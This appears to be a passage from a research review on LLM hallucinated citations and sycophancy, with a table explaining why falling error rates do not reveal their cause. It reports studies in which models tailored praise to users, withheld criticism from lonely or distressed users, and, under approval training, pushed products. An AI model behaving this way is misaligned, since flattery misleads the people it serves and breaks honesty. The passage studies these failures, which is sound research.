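Invented references are still common in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated ones. This doesn't contradict Queen and Zou, because the researchers who wrote those papers used earlier models. The invented references gave disproportionate credit to scholars who were already prominent, as one might expect if a model fills a gap with a likely name.

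### Invented references and flattery

Invented references have become rare, but Queen and Zou found that newer models are more inclined than older ones to adjust their praise to what the user seems to prefer. Flattery has not grown in general, though. Six of the eleven findings on flattery and deception no longer held, including the finding that models tended to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it.

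The difference may lie in what developers can check. They can check whether a reference exists and whether a model has kept to a correct answer, so training can reward the right behaviour in both cases. They have no such check for the quality of a user's poem, and if users or raters like praise, training may reward it, much as approval training led Llama to recommend products in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

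On this explanation, models improve where training detects the fault, whether or not the fault began as ignorance. This supports the general idea behind the honesty view, that incentives shape what models tell people. But the explanation rests on comparing a few of the 50 findings, and another possible explanation is that developers put more effort into references.

Flattery is also a different failure from inventing a reference. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Rajtmajer (2026) gave seven models posts from two Reddit forums, presented either as someone else's story or as the user's own. The models softened or withheld criticism when the post was presented as the user's own, especially if the user seemed lonely or distressed. They had made the same criticism when the story was someone else's, so ignorance can't explain why it was missing. In this respect, flattery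 is more like the behaviour of the censored models than like inventing a birthday.

More knowledge probably would not stop a model from flattering users, and a developer's choices clearly matter. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users less than ChatGPT-4o did when tested through the chat interface. It also found that a model accessed through the same programming interface behaved in the opposite way two months later. A long-term trend across many models can therefore hide large differences between individual products.

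### Why a falling error rate does not identify the cause

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and a later version gets 10 wrong. The table shows four ways this could happen.

| What changed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned new facts | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| It began to give answers that it had stored but suppressed | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| It began to abstain, and could identify its errors well | 70 | 10 | 20 |
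| It began to abstain, but could identify its errors only roughly | 45 | 10 | 45 |

The error rate is the same in every row. Counting right answers and abstentions shows whether a model knows more or is more cautious, but not whether it learned new facts in training or already knew them and was suppressing them. To tell that, researchers need to control what the model learns in training, as Casademunt and colleagues did by leaving the sensitive subjects out of their examples.

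The count also depends on whether hedged wrong answers are included. If the later version gave the same 30 wrong answers but hedged 20 of them, it would have 10 hallucinations under the narrow definition and 30 under the broad one.

Developers usually change many things between versions, including the training data, the rewards and the tools, so the near disappearance of invented references could have several causes at once. Models may have learned more titles, become better at looking them up, or stopped naming works they were unsure of. To find out which, researchers could turn off the search tools, ask for references on obscure subjects, and count both the real and the invented works the models name.
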